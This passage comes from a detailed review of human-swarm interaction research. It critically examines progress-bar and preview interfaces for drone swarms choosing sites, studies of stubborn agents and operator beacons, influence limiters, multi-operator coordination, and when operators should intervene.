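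The Informed icon has another number in the bottom right corner, for the site that the swarm currently rates highest. A blue bar shows the estimated likelihood that the swarm will choose that site. Seeing the two numbers together may be more useful than the bar. If they match, the operator can usually leave the swarm alone. If they differ, the swarm is leaning towards a site that its own agents rate below another one, which is the main reason to intervene. With the Simple version, the operator has to compare shades of green on the map to find this out. The number on the right may fluctuate early in a decision because it depends on a few noisy reports.

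### What the 50 per cent line stands for

The dotted line suggests that a swarm commits once half of its agents favour the same site, but under the rule that Cody and colleagues published, no agent has access to that share. Under that rule, an agent's chance of receiving the 15 matching messages it needs depends mostly on how much opposition the site has. The figures below again treat the messages as independent draws.

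| Leading site | Runner-up | Where the yellow bar stands | Chance that 15 messages in a row name the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | On the line | 0.015% |
| 50% | 5% | On the line | 24% |
| 35% | 2% | Well below the line | 43% |

Of the three swarms, the one with 35 per cent support is the most likely to commit soon, but its bar looks the least advanced. An operator who trusts the bars would wait too long to intervene in that swarm and might rush to intervene in the evenly split one.

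The line could be exact if the 2024 simulation compared each swarm's true support with a 50 per cent threshold. Real drones could not follow such a rule because they have no count for the whole swarm. The paper refers to the algorithm of Cody and colleagues, so its drones more likely used the message rule, which would make the line a rough guide. *Human collective visualization transparency* put commitment at 30 per cent support in what seems to be the same simulated task, which is another reason to treat the line as approximate.

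The orange part of the bar matters less than its size suggests, because commitment spreads so fast that the choice is practically fixed as soon as any orange appears. Its 50 per cent mark shows the operator when the swarm will leave, but by then no command can change the choice.

Designers could run simulations, record how much support the leading site had each time a first agent committed, and replace the single line with a band covering most of those cases.

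### How the previews work

In the Simple version, a check mark, a dash or a "not" symbol stands for a positive, neutral or negative effect on the swarm. The paper says only that the rule for choosing the symbol uses the sites with the highest and lowest values. Presumably investigating the best site or abandoning the worst one gets a check mark, and abandoning the best one gets a "not" symbol.

The Informed version puts arrows next to the hub icon. One shows whether the number of agents favouring the displayed site would rise or fall, and another shows the same for the likelihood of choosing the best site. A lightly shaded area above the existing bar shows the size of the expected change.

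The calculation applies the command to the current number of supporters at each site. For investigate, it adds 20 supporters to the selected site, though Cody and colleagues describe the command as moving ten. The yellow bar rises if the selected site is the leader, and the blue bar rises if it is the best site. For abandon, the calculation makes the site's supporters uncommitted, then divides them among the other sites in proportion to the support each already has.

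Suppose the operator of the swarm described above considers abandoning site A. The heuristic divides A's 90 supporters between B and C in the ratio 50 to 20.

| | Before the command | Heuristic's forecast | Once A's supporters have returned to the hub, before they choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Site B | 50 | 114 | 50 |
| Site C | 20 | 46 | 20 |
| Uncommitted | 40 | 40 | 130 |

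The forecast gives site B 57 per cent of the swarm, past the dotted line, but B would actually still have 25 per cent, and almost two thirds of the swarm would have no preference. Some of those agents would join B over the next minutes, while others would explore and might discover a new site. The paper calls the displayed figure the maximum support, so it is best read as an upper limit. An operator who reads it as a prediction would expect the swarm to commit almost at once.

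Read literally, the description of the Informed version has another gap, because the blue bar's preview is zero unless the operator has selected the best site. If site B is the best, the preview would show that abandoning the leading site A has no effect on B's chances, although removing a strong rival may be the most useful command. The Simple version may have a similar weakness. In a hard decision, the winning near site is often poor but not the worst, and a rule based only on the best and worst sites would probably show a dash for abandoning it.

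### Predicting a random process

Both versions forecast the outcome from current support and the ranking of the sites' values. They leave out distance, which determines how often a site's supporters are in the hub to recruit. They also leave out the decision model. Unaided swarms did far better on hard decisions with the bias-reducing model than with the original one, so a forecast that leaves out the model could not be right for both.

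Chance meetings in the hub can push a swarm towards one site or another, so even a perfect description of its current state would not determine the result. The blue bar allows for this in principle by showing a likelihood. A likelihood of 70 per cent is correct if swarms in that situation choose the site about seven times in ten. The paper gives no formula for the likelihood and does not report checking it against how often swarms chose the site. Bhagat Smith and colleagues suggest that forecasts based only on the current state may have been inaccurate and of little use because swarms are so random.

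Short-range prediction has worked better. *Human collective visualization transparency* cites a study of moving swarms in which a display showed each robot's expected position 20 seconds ahead. With this display, operators working under a communication delay did as well as operators without any delay. The redesigned previews look a minute or more ahead and predict what a group will decide, which is harder than predicting the positions of robots already in motion.

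The interface could give a more reliable preview by running the swarm's model forward from its current state, many times with the planned command and many times without it. The share of runs ending at the best site would estimate the likelihood of the swarm choosing that site. With 100 runs, an estimate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, and with 400 runs about 5, so showing small effects would require many runs and therefore a fast simulation. The interface would also have to estimate which sites the agents outside the hub support, because the simulation needs this as a starting point.

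### The study

The 25 participants used both versions, in random order, on easy and hard problems, though the counts by gender and by education each add up to 24. Their average age was about 37, whereas most operators in the earlier experiment were between 18 and 30. Each trial lasted until every swarm had made two decisions, or until ten minutes had passed and the swarms had made at least six decisions in total. The researchers tested situation awareness by asking one question a minute during the first six minutes.

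The table sets the results beside those of the earlier abstract display, as the paper does.

| | Informed | Simple | Earlier display |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions correct | 89.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| Easy decisions correct | 91.8% | 96.9% | 94.4% |
| Hard decisions correct | 87.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Mean decision time | 4.4 min | 4.4 min | 4.0 min |
| Mean value of the chosen site, hard decisions | 97.0 | 95.9 | 92.0 |
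| Commands per decision | 5.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Investigate commands per decision | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Abandon commands per decision | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Best site's share of all abandoned sites | 13.2% | 6.9% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers to the awareness questions | 64.4% | 63.8% | 89.9% |

(The command counts leave out decisions in which the operator gave no command.)

The Informed version did better on hard decisions and the Simple version on easy ones, but neither difference was significant. Each operator made at most eight hard decisions, so the 6.5-point gap on those amounts to about half a decision per operator. If an operator's scores with the two versions were unrelated, a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. The researchers suggest that discrete symbols suited easy problems, and that the arrows and the blue bar helped with harder ones.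 That may be right, but chance would also explain the pattern.

Operators chose significantly better sites in hard decisions with the Informed version (p < 0.01), but only by about one point on a 100-point scale. Two other significant results, also in hard decisions, favoured the Simple version. The best site made up 6.5 per cent of the sites that Simple users abandoned, compared with 14.3 per cent for Informed users, and Simple users made fewer left clicks on hubs (p = 0.04 for both). The paper's tables compare the two versions on 20 measures, each for easy, hard and all decisions. If the researchers tested all 60 combinations, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance alone, and they found three. The site-value result is the least likely to be due to chance.

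Bhagat Smith and colleagues expected the Informed version to improve operators' understanding and results, but concluded that the study did not support this. They think the arrows may have confused people, and that the two versions may have performed alike because both used the same heuristic.

### Is the redesign better than the earlier display?

The paper concludes that the progress bars improved transparency and the joint performance of operators and swarms. This conclusion rests mostly on a comparison with the earlier display, whose figures match those of the 28 operators who used the bias-reducing model in the experiment by Cody and colleagues. No participant used both the old display and a new one.

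The tasks differed too. In the earlier experiment, a site disappeared once a swarm had moved there, so later decisions could involve as few as three sites and were often easier. In 2024, each swarm always had at least four sites to choose from and the difficulty was fixed, which the researchers say is why decisions took longer. The redesigned display might still have improved accuracy, because operators using it got about as many decisions right on a harder task. It is not known how much harder the task was, and the paper does not report how the 2024 swarms did without an operator, so the operators' contribution can't be measured.

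Chosen sites had an average value of about 96 with the Informed version and 95 with the Simple one, compared with 92 before. The change of task could have favoured the redesign on this measure. When earlier sites vanished, the best one left within a swarm's range might have been mediocre, so a swarm that correctly chose it would still have lowered the average.

The paper also credits the redesign with more consistent accuracy, and this seems to be an artefact. It lists a standard deviation of 32.1 points for the earlier display and of 12.4 and 15.3 for the new ones. The earlier figure describes single decisions, each of which is either right (100) or wrong (0). For a success rate $p$, the standard deviation of such scores is

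$$100\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 100\sqrt{0.884 \times 0.116} \approx 32.$$

The new figures appear to describe each operator's average over a trial. Averaging eight decisions divides the spread by $\sqrt{8}$, which gives about 11 points even if consistency did not change.

The click counts need a similar correction. According to the paper, operators clicked between 1.5 and 7.3 times as much with the earlier display. But the earlier counts appear to cover an easy part and a hard part together, about 20 minutes in total, while the new "overall" figures average one easy and one hard trial of about ten minutes each. Adding the clicks from the two new trials gives a fairer comparison.

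| Clicks per operator, easy and hard together | Informed | Simple | Earlier display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left clicks on hubs | 162 | 133 | 122 |
| Right clicks on hubs (open or close a window) | 55 | 75 | 31 |
| Left clicks on sites | 143 | 134 | 186 |
| Right clicks on sites (open or close a window) | 22 | 25 | 82 |

By this count, operators opened and closed site windows about a quarter as often as before. This fits the purpose of the new icon, which let them see the leading site's support without opening a window. They clicked on hubs at least as often as before and seem to have used hub windows more, perhaps because they wanted the exact number of agents in each stage.

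### More commands, and more of the decision

Operators gave about twice as many commands per decision as with the earlier display. The researchers interpret this as greater involvement and credit the previews with encouraging helpful commands, such as investigating the best site. The number of agents those commands moved may have grown by a larger factor. If each investigate command moved 20 agents in 2024 and 10 before, operators added about 70 supporters per decision with the Informed version and 60 with the Simple one, compared with 19 earlier.

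Sixty supporters are enough to permit a decide command without the swarm recruiting any itself. Even with the operator-driven baseline, operators of the abstract display added only about 47 per decision. These figures are rough because some commands went to different sites and the hub may have had too few agents for some. But they raise the possibility that operators with the redesigned display were making much of the choice themselves. The study did not report workload, so it is unclear how demanding this was for them.

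Operators also seem to have chosen better when to intervene. They influenced 78 per cent of easy decisions and 94 per cent of hard ones with the Simple version, and 86 and 99 per cent with the Informed version. With the earlier display they influenced 90 and 93 per cent, so they stepped in almost as often when the swarm was likely to succeed alone. The progress bar may have helped them recognise swarms that needed no help. But the researchers held the difficulty of decisions constant only in the new study, which could also have made easy and hard cases easier to tell apart.

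### Abandoning the best site less often, or more?

The best site's share of all abandoned sites fell from 43.6 per cent with the earlier display to 13.2 per cent with the Informed version and 6.9 per cent with the Simple one. With four sites to choose from, an operator who abandoned sites at random would abandon the best one 25 per cent of the time. Operators therefore did worse than chance with the earlier display and clearly better than chance with the other two, plausibly because of a preview that warns against abandoning the best site.

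The share does not measure how often the mistake happened, because operators now abandoned about ten times as many sites. Multiplying the share by the number of abandon commands gives a rough rate per decision:

| | Abandon commands per decision | Share aimed at the best site | Best site abandoned, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier display | 0.1 | 43.6% | 4 |
| Simple | 1.0 | 6.9% | 7 |
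| Informed | 1.3 | 13.2% | 17 |

The earlier count of abandon commands is probably too low, since it conflicts with the number of interventions. That number implies at least 0.18 abandon commands per decision, which would mean operators abandoned the best site about 8 times per 100 decisions. Even with that correction, the table doesn't show that operators abandoned the best site less often per decision. They became better at choosing which sites to rule out, but they also ruled out many more.

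The redesign more clearly reduced repeated commands. With the earlier display, an average of 2.7 per cent of abandon commands were for a site the operator had already abandoned, compared with 0.1 per cent with the Informed version and none with the Simple one. The redesign puts a large red X over an abandoned site, so operators do not have to wait for the site's support to reach zero to believe the command has worked. It also splits the command log into two panes. The researchers made both changes at once, so either could have caused the drop.

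### Why operators answered fewer questions correctly

The share of correct answers fell from about 90 per cent with the earlier display to 64 per cent with both new versions, and it dropped at every level of situation awareness. For questions about the present, it fell from 92 per cent to 71 with the Informed version and 67 with the Simple one. For questions about the future, it fell from 90 per cent to 64 with the Informed version and 60 with the Simple one, although the redesign was supposed to help most with prediction.

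Bhagat Smith and colleagues attribute the fall to a harder task and harder questions. They replaced yes-or-no questions, such as whether a swarm was likely to select a certain site, with questions such as which swarm could reach its best site faster by investigating a given one. That question has four possible answers and requires the operator to compare several possible futures. The lower chance of a lucky guess does not explain the fall by itself. Suppose that all the earlier questions were yes-or-no, that all the new ones had four possible answers, and that operators guessed whenever they did not know. A score of 90 per cent would then mean that they knew about 80 per cent of the answers, and a score of 64 per cent that they knew about 52. The gap is as large as before, so it must come from the reasoning the questions required, the task, the people or the display.

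The researchers nevertheless concluded that the redesigned interfaces gave operators a better understanding of the swarms, because operators made better choices about which sites to abandon. This is weak evidence, since an operator can follow a check mark without knowing why the swarm is in trouble. The preview could improve commands while leaving understanding unchanged or even reducing it. The awareness scores are consistent with this possibility, but the harder questions could explain them equally well.

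### What would settle it

Both versions had the new hub bar, the red X, the revised command log and some form of preview, so the study cannot show which of these changes helped. Comparing Simple with Informed tests only whether more detailed predictions are better than symbols. Roundtree and colleagues warned in 2020 that design elements that work well separately can interact badly when combined, so it is risky to assume that each change was an improvement.

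A follow-up could give the same operators the old hub box, the new bar alone, and the bar with previews, all on sites of equal difficulty. The researchers could ask the same awareness questions each time, measure workload, and record when operators intervened relative to when the swarm committed. They could also record every likelihood the blue bar displayed and the site the swarm eventually chose. Operators' commands would change some of those outcomes, so the researchers would also need runs without commands from the same starting states. About 100 such runs at each displayed level would show, to within roughly 10 percentage points, whether a swarm with its blue bar at 70 per cent chose the best site 70 per cent of the time.

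## Indirect influence, and how much of it an operator should have

The investigate, abandon and decide commands each act on the supporters of one site. An operator can also bias the choice without assigning any agent to a site, by changing where agents search, how long they spend in each stage, or what they count as a good site. The swarm then builds support by its usual rules and may still not choose what the operator intended. Crandall and colleagues sorted the possible controls into four categories.

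| Category | Example | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Virtual beacons that attract or repel explorers | Which sites agents discover | Needs frequent attention and good information |
| Parametric | Longer or shorter times for exploring, advertising or resting | How fast support builds up | Hard to use without understanding the swarm |
| Strategic | New weights for the features of a site | How every agent values every site | The swarm cannot correct a bad decision |
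| By association | A few agents under the operator's control | Which opinions other agents meet | Needs contact with those agents |

### Beacons, rates and weights

The operator places a beacon by marking a point on the map. Exploring robots that come near it tend to move towards it, or to scatter if it is a repelling beacon. Crandall and colleagues deliberately limited the beacons' influence. Each robot has a chance of ignoring a beacon, the beacon expires, and the operator has to wait before placing another. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the swarm stuck in one place. They also make it hard for an operator to force a bad site on the swarm by mistake, because some robots keep searching elsewhere.

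Rate control changes how quickly agents move between stages. If visibility is poor and the robots keep advertising bad sites, the operator can shorten the time they spend advertising, which sends them back to searching, without knowing where a better site might be. One setting affects the whole swarm and needs little supervision afterwards. However, its effect is hard to predict, since speeding up a slow swarm may lead it to a worse site, as stronger signalling could in the 2016 bee model.

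Re-weighting changes the values themselves. Suppose agents score each site as 0.8 times its size plus 0.2 times its safety. A large, exposed site with a size of 0.9 and a safety of 0.4 scores 0.80, and a smaller, sheltered one with a size of 0.7 and a safety of 0.9 scores 0.74. If the operator learns of a threat and changes the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the scores become 0.60 and 0.82. The drones' original model multiplies value by number of supporters, so even with the new weights, the sheltered site would recruit faster only if it had more than about 73 per cent as many supporters as the exposed one.

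Every robot uses the same weights, so if the operator chooses them badly, all the robots make the same error and none can correct the others. Crandall and colleagues consider strategic controls riskier than beacons for this reason. By 2017 they had implemented the beacons but were still considering rate control and developing re-weighting.

### A few agents that never change their mind

Crandall and colleagues left control by association out of their design because the hub knows too little about the movements of individual robots. In a simpler version that needs no steering, the operator could have a few agents support one site permanently, whatever other agents signal to them. Researchers call these agents zealots or stubborn agents. They have less power than the two drones that a decide command commits, because they pass on only an opinion, which a recruit may later drop.

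How many it takes depends first on whether the other agents can judge the sites. De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues (2021), in *Robot swarm democracy*, simulated 1,000 agents choosing between site A and site B, which was up to twice as good. About 12 stubborn agents always supported B, and the researchers varied the number supporting A. The ordinary agents copied their neighbours by direct switching. When they could not judge quality, a slight surplus of stubborn agents for A was enough to bring the swarm to A, even if B was twice as good. When they could, A needed more stubborn agents the better B was. The paper's equations, which matched its simulations, give the number at which the ordinary agents split evenly:

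| How much better site B is | Stubborn agents for A, if the others cannot judge quality | Stubborn agents for A, if the others can |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 13 | 37 |
| 10 per cent | 13 | 60 |
| 50 per cent | 13 | 210 |
| 100 per cent | 13 | 350 |

Antonic, Zakir and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Robustness of Heterogeneous Decision-Makers Against Stubborn Individuals*, modelled the case in which every stubborn agent supports the worse site and advertises it as often as possible. They counted a decision once 70 per cent of the ordinary agents agreed. With direct switching, their equations have a simple solution. Let $q$ be the quality of the worse site divided by that of the better one, and $z$ the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones. The share of ordinary agents that end up supporting the worse site is

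$$\frac{z}{1-q},$$

or all of them if this exceeds 1. The swarm therefore chooses the better site if $z$ is at most $0.3(1-q)$ and the worse one if $z$ is at least $0.7(1-q)$. In between, it stays undecided. If the worse site is 90 per cent as good, three stubborn agents per hundred ordinary ones still allow the right choice, and seven produce the wrong one. If it is half as good, the limits are 15 and 35.

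Ordinary agents that follow the majority of eight neighbours are harder to sway than agents that copy one, but they have to read eight times as many messages. Antonic and colleagues found that some agents in a direct-switching swarm can skip this extra reading. When 15 to 20 per cent copied a single neighbour and the rest followed the majority, the swarm did as well on average as when every agent followed the majority.

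Cross-inhibition makes a swarm harder to move once it agrees. Suppose the swarm has converged on a site worth 0.9 and the operator wants to move it to one worth 1.0. With direct switching, even a few supporters of the better site would eventually win the others over. Solving the equations of Antonic and colleagues for cross-inhibition shows that the swarm stays at the worse site unless the better one has stubborn supporters equal to about 13 per cent of the ordinary agents. In a swarm of 200, that is about 23 agents, which is a lot to hold in reserve.

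Stubborn agents on both sides have a different effect. Reina, Zakir and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities*, tested this with 100 Kilobots choosing between two equally good options. With direct switching, two stubborn robots on each side kept the swarm undecided for most of an hour. With cross-inhibition, the swarm quickly agreed and stayed in agreement despite ten on each side. With 15 on each side it often reached a large majority, but the majority changed sides more than once. If $s$ is the share of the whole swarm that is stubborn on each side, the model has two stable outcomes as long as

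$$5s^2 - 6s + 1 > 0,$$

that is, while $s$ is below 0.2 and stubborn agents make up less than 40 per cent of the swarm. The predicted majority shrinks before that point, from 79 per cent with ten stubborn robots on each side to 66 per cent with 15, and random fluctuations can overturn a smaller majority more easily.

Like independent sensing, a moderate number of stubborn agents on both sides can make cross-inhibition more accurate. De Masi and colleagues also cite earlier work that used stubborn agents to help a swarm cope with a changing environment. But when Zakir and colleagues simulated robots that copied their neighbours, a small bias cancelled the effect of an 8 per cent advantage in quality. About 5 per cent of updates came from non-social sources, such as stubborn robots, and three quarters of those updates favoured the worse option.

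None of these studies had an operator, and nearly all the models let any agent meet any other, whereas the drones meet only in the hub. The thresholds are therefore rough guides to how much influence a few agents would give an operator. They apply equally to broken or hijacked robots, so if an operator can redirect a swarm with seven stubborn agents, an attacker can too.

### Why influence costs fault tolerance

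Crandall and colleagues make this argument more generally, concluding that in any swarm organised around a hub, more operator influence means less fault tolerance. The reports of other robots outweigh one robot's bad reading, but an operator's input reaches many robots at once, so the others may not outweigh a mistake in it. The more closely the robots follow the operator, the more the mistake affects the swarm.

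How much fault tolerance the swarm loses as the operator gains influence depends on the design. The paper sketches three hypothetical curves, but has no measurements of them. In the best case, the swarm keeps nearly all its fault tolerance until the operator's influence becomes quite strong. In the middle case, it loses as much tolerance as the operator gains influence. In the worst case, it loses a great deal even when the operator's influence is weak.

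To get the best curve, Crandall and colleagues suggest that the swarm should keep five abilities from Millonas's earlier work on collective intelligence. It should make simple calculations about space and time, respond to quality, avoid putting all its resources into one narrow course, ignore minor fluctuations, and change its behaviour when the change is worthwhile. These abilities help explain the problem with a very strong beacon, which sends most of the robots to one place and leaves few to report that another site is better.

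The argument covers faults that enter through the operator, but an operator can also repair faults that the swarm cannot, such as bad tuning. Up to a point, more influence may therefore make the whole system more reliable. Ashcraft's master's thesis, *Moderating Influence as a Design Principle for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), proposes a middle range of influence in which the swarm benefits from good input without suffering much from bad input. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall looked for that range in the study they published the same year.

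### A strong beacon and a weak one

Ashcraft and colleagues used a swarm modelled on honeybees, like the one in the 2017 paper. Without an operator's influence, the swarm's success depended heavily on its surroundings. Fifty robots chose the best of six equally distant sites in 65 per cent of runs, but the best of 48 in only 39 per cent. Adding robots made the swarm more accurate but slower. When they moved the best of 20 sites 150 per cent farther out than the others, a swarm of 100 chose it 52 per cent less often.

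They then compared two attracting beacons. The weak one has a 0.8 probability of attracting an exploring robot that comes within its radius. The strong one does the same, and also sends out some of the robots waiting in the hub. These robots ignore any site outside the beacon's radius. Few robots are still exploring late in a decision, so the weak beacon then has almost no robots to attract, while the strong one keeps working until the swarm converges.

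In one simulation, an operator received possibly false information about four equally distant sites and kept placing beacons on the site that seemed best, regardless of what the robots reported. With the strong beacon, the operator could push the swarm to any site, however bad. With the weak beacon, the swarm chose the best site more often despite the operator.

In another simulation, the best site lay behind traps that destroyed robots, and an operator who did not know about the traps tried to attract robots to it. The swarm lost at least 80 per cent of its robots with the strong beacon and at most 21 per cent with the weak one. Enough robots survived with the weak beacon for the swarm to choose another site, but the strong beacon might leave too few to reach a decision.

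These simulations gave the operator bad information and no ability to learn, so they show how much harm each beacon allows, but not how often a real operator would cause it. The strong beacon is also useful because it can correct the swarm late in a decision, when the weak one can't.

### An automatic limiter

Ashcraft and colleagues wanted the swarm to follow good input and resist bad input without anyone knowing in advance which was which. Their software, the Influence Verification and Adjustment Module, limits the strong beacon by letting only one to five robots leave the hub in its direction, depending on how far away the beacon is. The module sends no more until robots come back from that direction. If the robots fly into traps, few or none return, and the module stops sending others after them.

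The first test used two simulated operators. One kept placing beacons on the site that the initial information rated highest. The other began in the same way but updated its information from the robots' reports. Each operator started with accurate information in some runs, information that left out the best site in others, and information that gave wrong values in the rest. The three environments were designed to be difficult. Without an operator, the swarm chose the best site in 103 of 300 runs, or 34 per cent.

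| Best site chosen | Simulated operator that ignored reports | Simulated operator that used reports | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 33% | 46% | 69% |
| Low influence | 34% | 42% | 61% |
| Low influence with the limiter | 52% | 63% | 50% |

The limiter helped both simulated operators, mainly when their information was wrong. With false values, for example, the operator that ignored reports reached the best site in 11 of 30 runs with the limiter, compared with one run with low influence and none with high influence. With accurate information, it succeeded in 29 of 30 runs with the limiter, so the limiter did almost nothing to reduce its success.

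### What happened with 36 people

In the user study, operators with high influence could have eight beacons active at once, and those with low influence could have one. All three groups used the strong beacon, so "low influence" here does not refer to the weak beacon of the earlier simulations. Each beacon lasted about seven seconds. Each group had 12 people, and each person supervised one deployment at each level of information quality. The table gives the number of successes in each set of 12 trials.

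| Best site chosen | Accurate information | Best site missing | Wrong values | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Low influence | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 22 of 36 (61%) |
| Low influence with the limiter | 9 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| All groups | 26 of 36 (72%) | 16 of 36 (44%) | 23 of 36 (64%) | 65 of 108 (60%) |

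With people's help the swarm reached 60 per cent, well above the 34 per cent it reached unaided, and every group beat the unaided swarm. Low influence did best when the information was accurate, and high influence did best when it was faulty.

The trap simulations might suggest the opposite, since high influence was dangerous there when combined with bad information. Ashcraft and colleagues explain the result by how people behaved. Operators with high influence used beacons more freely and were more inclined to explore and to check the site values on the screen. With several beacons, they could test several places at once. They placed the most beacons, about 23 a minute, when the best site was missing from the map. A person with accurate information has nothing to check, so extra beacons mostly interfere with a swarm that needs only a push in the right direction.

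Missing information also hurt performance more than wrong values. When the values were wrong, every site was still on the map, so an operator could send robots to each one and compare their reports. When the best site was missing, the operator had to search for it without knowing it existed. Low-influence operators in that condition succeeded in a third of trials, about as often as the swarm alone.

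The interaction between influence and information was significant (p = 0.02), as was the effect of information (p = 0.03), but influence alone had no significant effect (p = 0.29). Of all 36 pairs of conditions, eight differed significantly, where chance alone would produce about two. Only one of the eight compared two levels of influence with the same information. In that pair, high influence beat the limiter when the values were wrong. With accurate information, low influence had 11 successes against 6 for high influence, but this difference was not significant. Each person used only one level of influence, so some of the differences between groups may reflect the people in them.

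The limiter came first of the three with both simulated operators but last with people. It trailed plain low influence by only four trials out of 36, so it is unclear from the tests whether it did any harm, but its advantage with simulated operators did not carry over. Those operators used beacons to push a single site, which the limiter was built to restrain. People also used beacons to explore and to break ties, and for that they needed more robots to follow the beacons than the limiter allowed. Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that the right amount of influence depends at least on the operator's skill and the accuracy of their information, and that the limiter needs a redesign.

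### Swarms that never decided

Not all the failures were wrong choices, because they include the 14 trials that ended without a decision.

| People | Trials without a decision | Best site chosen, when the swarm decided |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | 7 of 36 | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| Low influence | 1 of 36 | 22 of 35 (63%) |
| Low influence with the limiter | 6 of 36 | 18 of 30 (60%) |

The two causes of undecided trials, constant operator input and ties between similar sites, call for opposite remedies. Robots in this swarm move to a new site only when every robot in the hub is signalling for departure, and an operator who keeps placing beacons can prevent this. This happened particularly in the high-influence group, where four of the seven undecided trials came with accurate information, when operators had the least reason to keep searching.

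With the limiter, ties were a problem because operators could not influence the swarm strongly enough to break them. Without the limiter, only one low-influence trial ended undecided, so a single strong beacon seems to have been enough to break most ties.

Ashcraft and colleagues suggest letting the human make the final choice. Operators spent most of each simulation persuading the swarm to converge, and the researchers think a direct command would have saved much of this time with little change in which site won. The results for high influence fit this idea, since 86 per cent of the decisions the swarm reached were correct. But the study did not test such a command, and operators might not have chosen correctly in the trials without a decision. A direct command would also remove the protection that a weak beacon gives, because an operator with false information could send the swarm straight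 to a bad site. The drones' decide command, with its 30 per cent condition, is one compromise.

### Several operators, each with a swarm

When several operators each guide a swarm, they also have to avoid claiming the same site. In *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms*, Grosh and Goodrich (2020) simulated four hubs choosing among eight randomly placed sites, with one simulated operator at each hub. The swarms shared a score, which was the total quality of the sites they chose, counting each site only once. Grosh and Goodrich call this the best-m-of-n problem.

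They deliberately gave the operators soft influence, through two commands. The promote site command asked agents waiting in the hub to investigate a site, and agents ignored it about two thirds of the time. Whether or not an agent obeyed, it then took no more promote commands for a while. The reject commit command made every agent considering a site forget it. Agents could not refuse this command, but each operator could use it only once in a mission. It let an operator stop a swarm from taking a site that another operator had claimed, without controlling what the swarm did next.

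The operators spent the first 35 per cent of the mission collecting reports, and the rest coordinating and acting. In a hierarchy, three operators reported to a leader, who assigned the sites. In a team, each operator claimed the best unclaimed site and told the others, and if claims conflicted, the earlier one stood. The researchers varied how long a message took to arrive and how long an operator had to wait between messages, each from 5 to 95 per cent of the coordination phase. They ran 30 simulations for each combination and measured how often the swarms chose the best set of sites among those they had discovered.

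Hierarchies performed almost perfectly until message delays exceeded 45 per cent of the coordination phase, or the required wait between messages exceeded 65 per cent of it, and then failed abruptly. The first limit probably arises because a report to the leader and the order back take two message delays, so no order can arrive in time once each delay exceeds half of the phase. A team member can act on its own claim at once, so team performance declined gradually, to a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent; the researchers had expected about 50. In poor conditions, teams did slightly better than hierarchies or no differently.

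Grosh and Goodrich conclude that hierarchies work better when communication is good and teams work better when it is bad. Across all the data, performance was related to the type of organisation and the communication conditions (p < 0.0001), but most differences between a team and a hierarchy under the same conditions were not significant. The simulated operators also followed fixed rules and never became overloaded or lost track of a claim. Ashcraft and colleagues' limiter worked with simulated operators and then failed with people, so the ranking of teams and hierarchies also needs testing with people.

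## Stepping in too early or too late

An operator who can redirect a swarm also has to decide when to do it. An intervention is too late if sending the same command sooner would have led to a better result, and too early if waiting would have. An operator who acts too early might, for example, back the wrong site on little evidence or override a swarm that was about to choose well by itself. The operator never sees what would have happened otherwise, so they can learn little about timing from one good or bad outcome.

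### What waiting costs and what it gains

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that a poor site leads the best one by 4 supporters, and that the lead grows exponentially at 0.8 per minute, which means it doubles every 52 seconds. To cancel the lead after $t$ minutes, the operator has to add

$$L(t) = 4e^{0.8t}$$

supporters to the best site. That is 4 agents at once, 20 after two minutes and 98 after four. In the bee equations, the growth rate of a lead falls as uncommitted agents run out, so a real lead would level off. This doesn't help a late operator much, because the investigate command can only move uncommitted agents.

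Acting at once has its own cost, because early reports are unreliable. Suppose that two sites are worth 0.9 and 1.0, and that each visit produces a reading with a typical (standard) error of 0.1. After $n$ visits to each site, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $0.1\sqrt{2/n}$. The chance that the worse site looks better is therefore

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{n/2}\right),$$

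where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 16 per cent after two visits each and 2 per cent after eight. If the best site has three rivals worth 0.9 instead of one, the chance that at least one of them looks better after two visits is about 32 per cent. The drones may do better than this. If 10 per cent is the largest error a drone can make, and all smaller errors are equally likely, the chance of misranking two sites after two visits is only about 4 per cent. Even so, the interface of Cody and colleagues shows a site's value after two supporters have returned, which is when the ranking is least reliable.

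The best site may also be missing from the map, since agents find distant sites more slowly. If the swarm takes 15 seconds on average to find a site 150 metres away, it takes about a minute on average to find an equally good one 350 metres away, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it still has not found that site after a minute.

The table puts these costs side by side, assuming that each known site receives four visits a minute.

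| Time waited | Agents needed to cancel the lead | Investigate commands | Chance of misranking two known sites | Chance that the far site is still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 6 | 1 | 16% | 61% |
| 1 minute | 9 | 1 | 8% | 37% |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 2 | 2% | 14% |
| 4 minutes | 98 | 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

With these rates, waiting two minutes instead of 30 seconds takes one extra command and removes most of the risk of a mistake. Waiting another two minutes takes eight more commands and reduces the risk much less. The best moment to step in depends on the rates. If the lead grew twice as fast, the operator would need 98 agents after only two minutes. Operators of the original model were probably closer to this faster case, since its swarms took 3.2 minutes on average to finish a hard decision alone.

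An operator who suspects that a distant site is underrated can ease the dilemma with one investigate command, which sends ten agents to assess the site. At 350 metres, they return within about 42 seconds. Ten visits to each of the two sites would reduce the chance of misranking them to about 1 per cent. However, the command also gives the investigated site ten supporters, so the test favours that site.

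### Where the idea of waiting comes from

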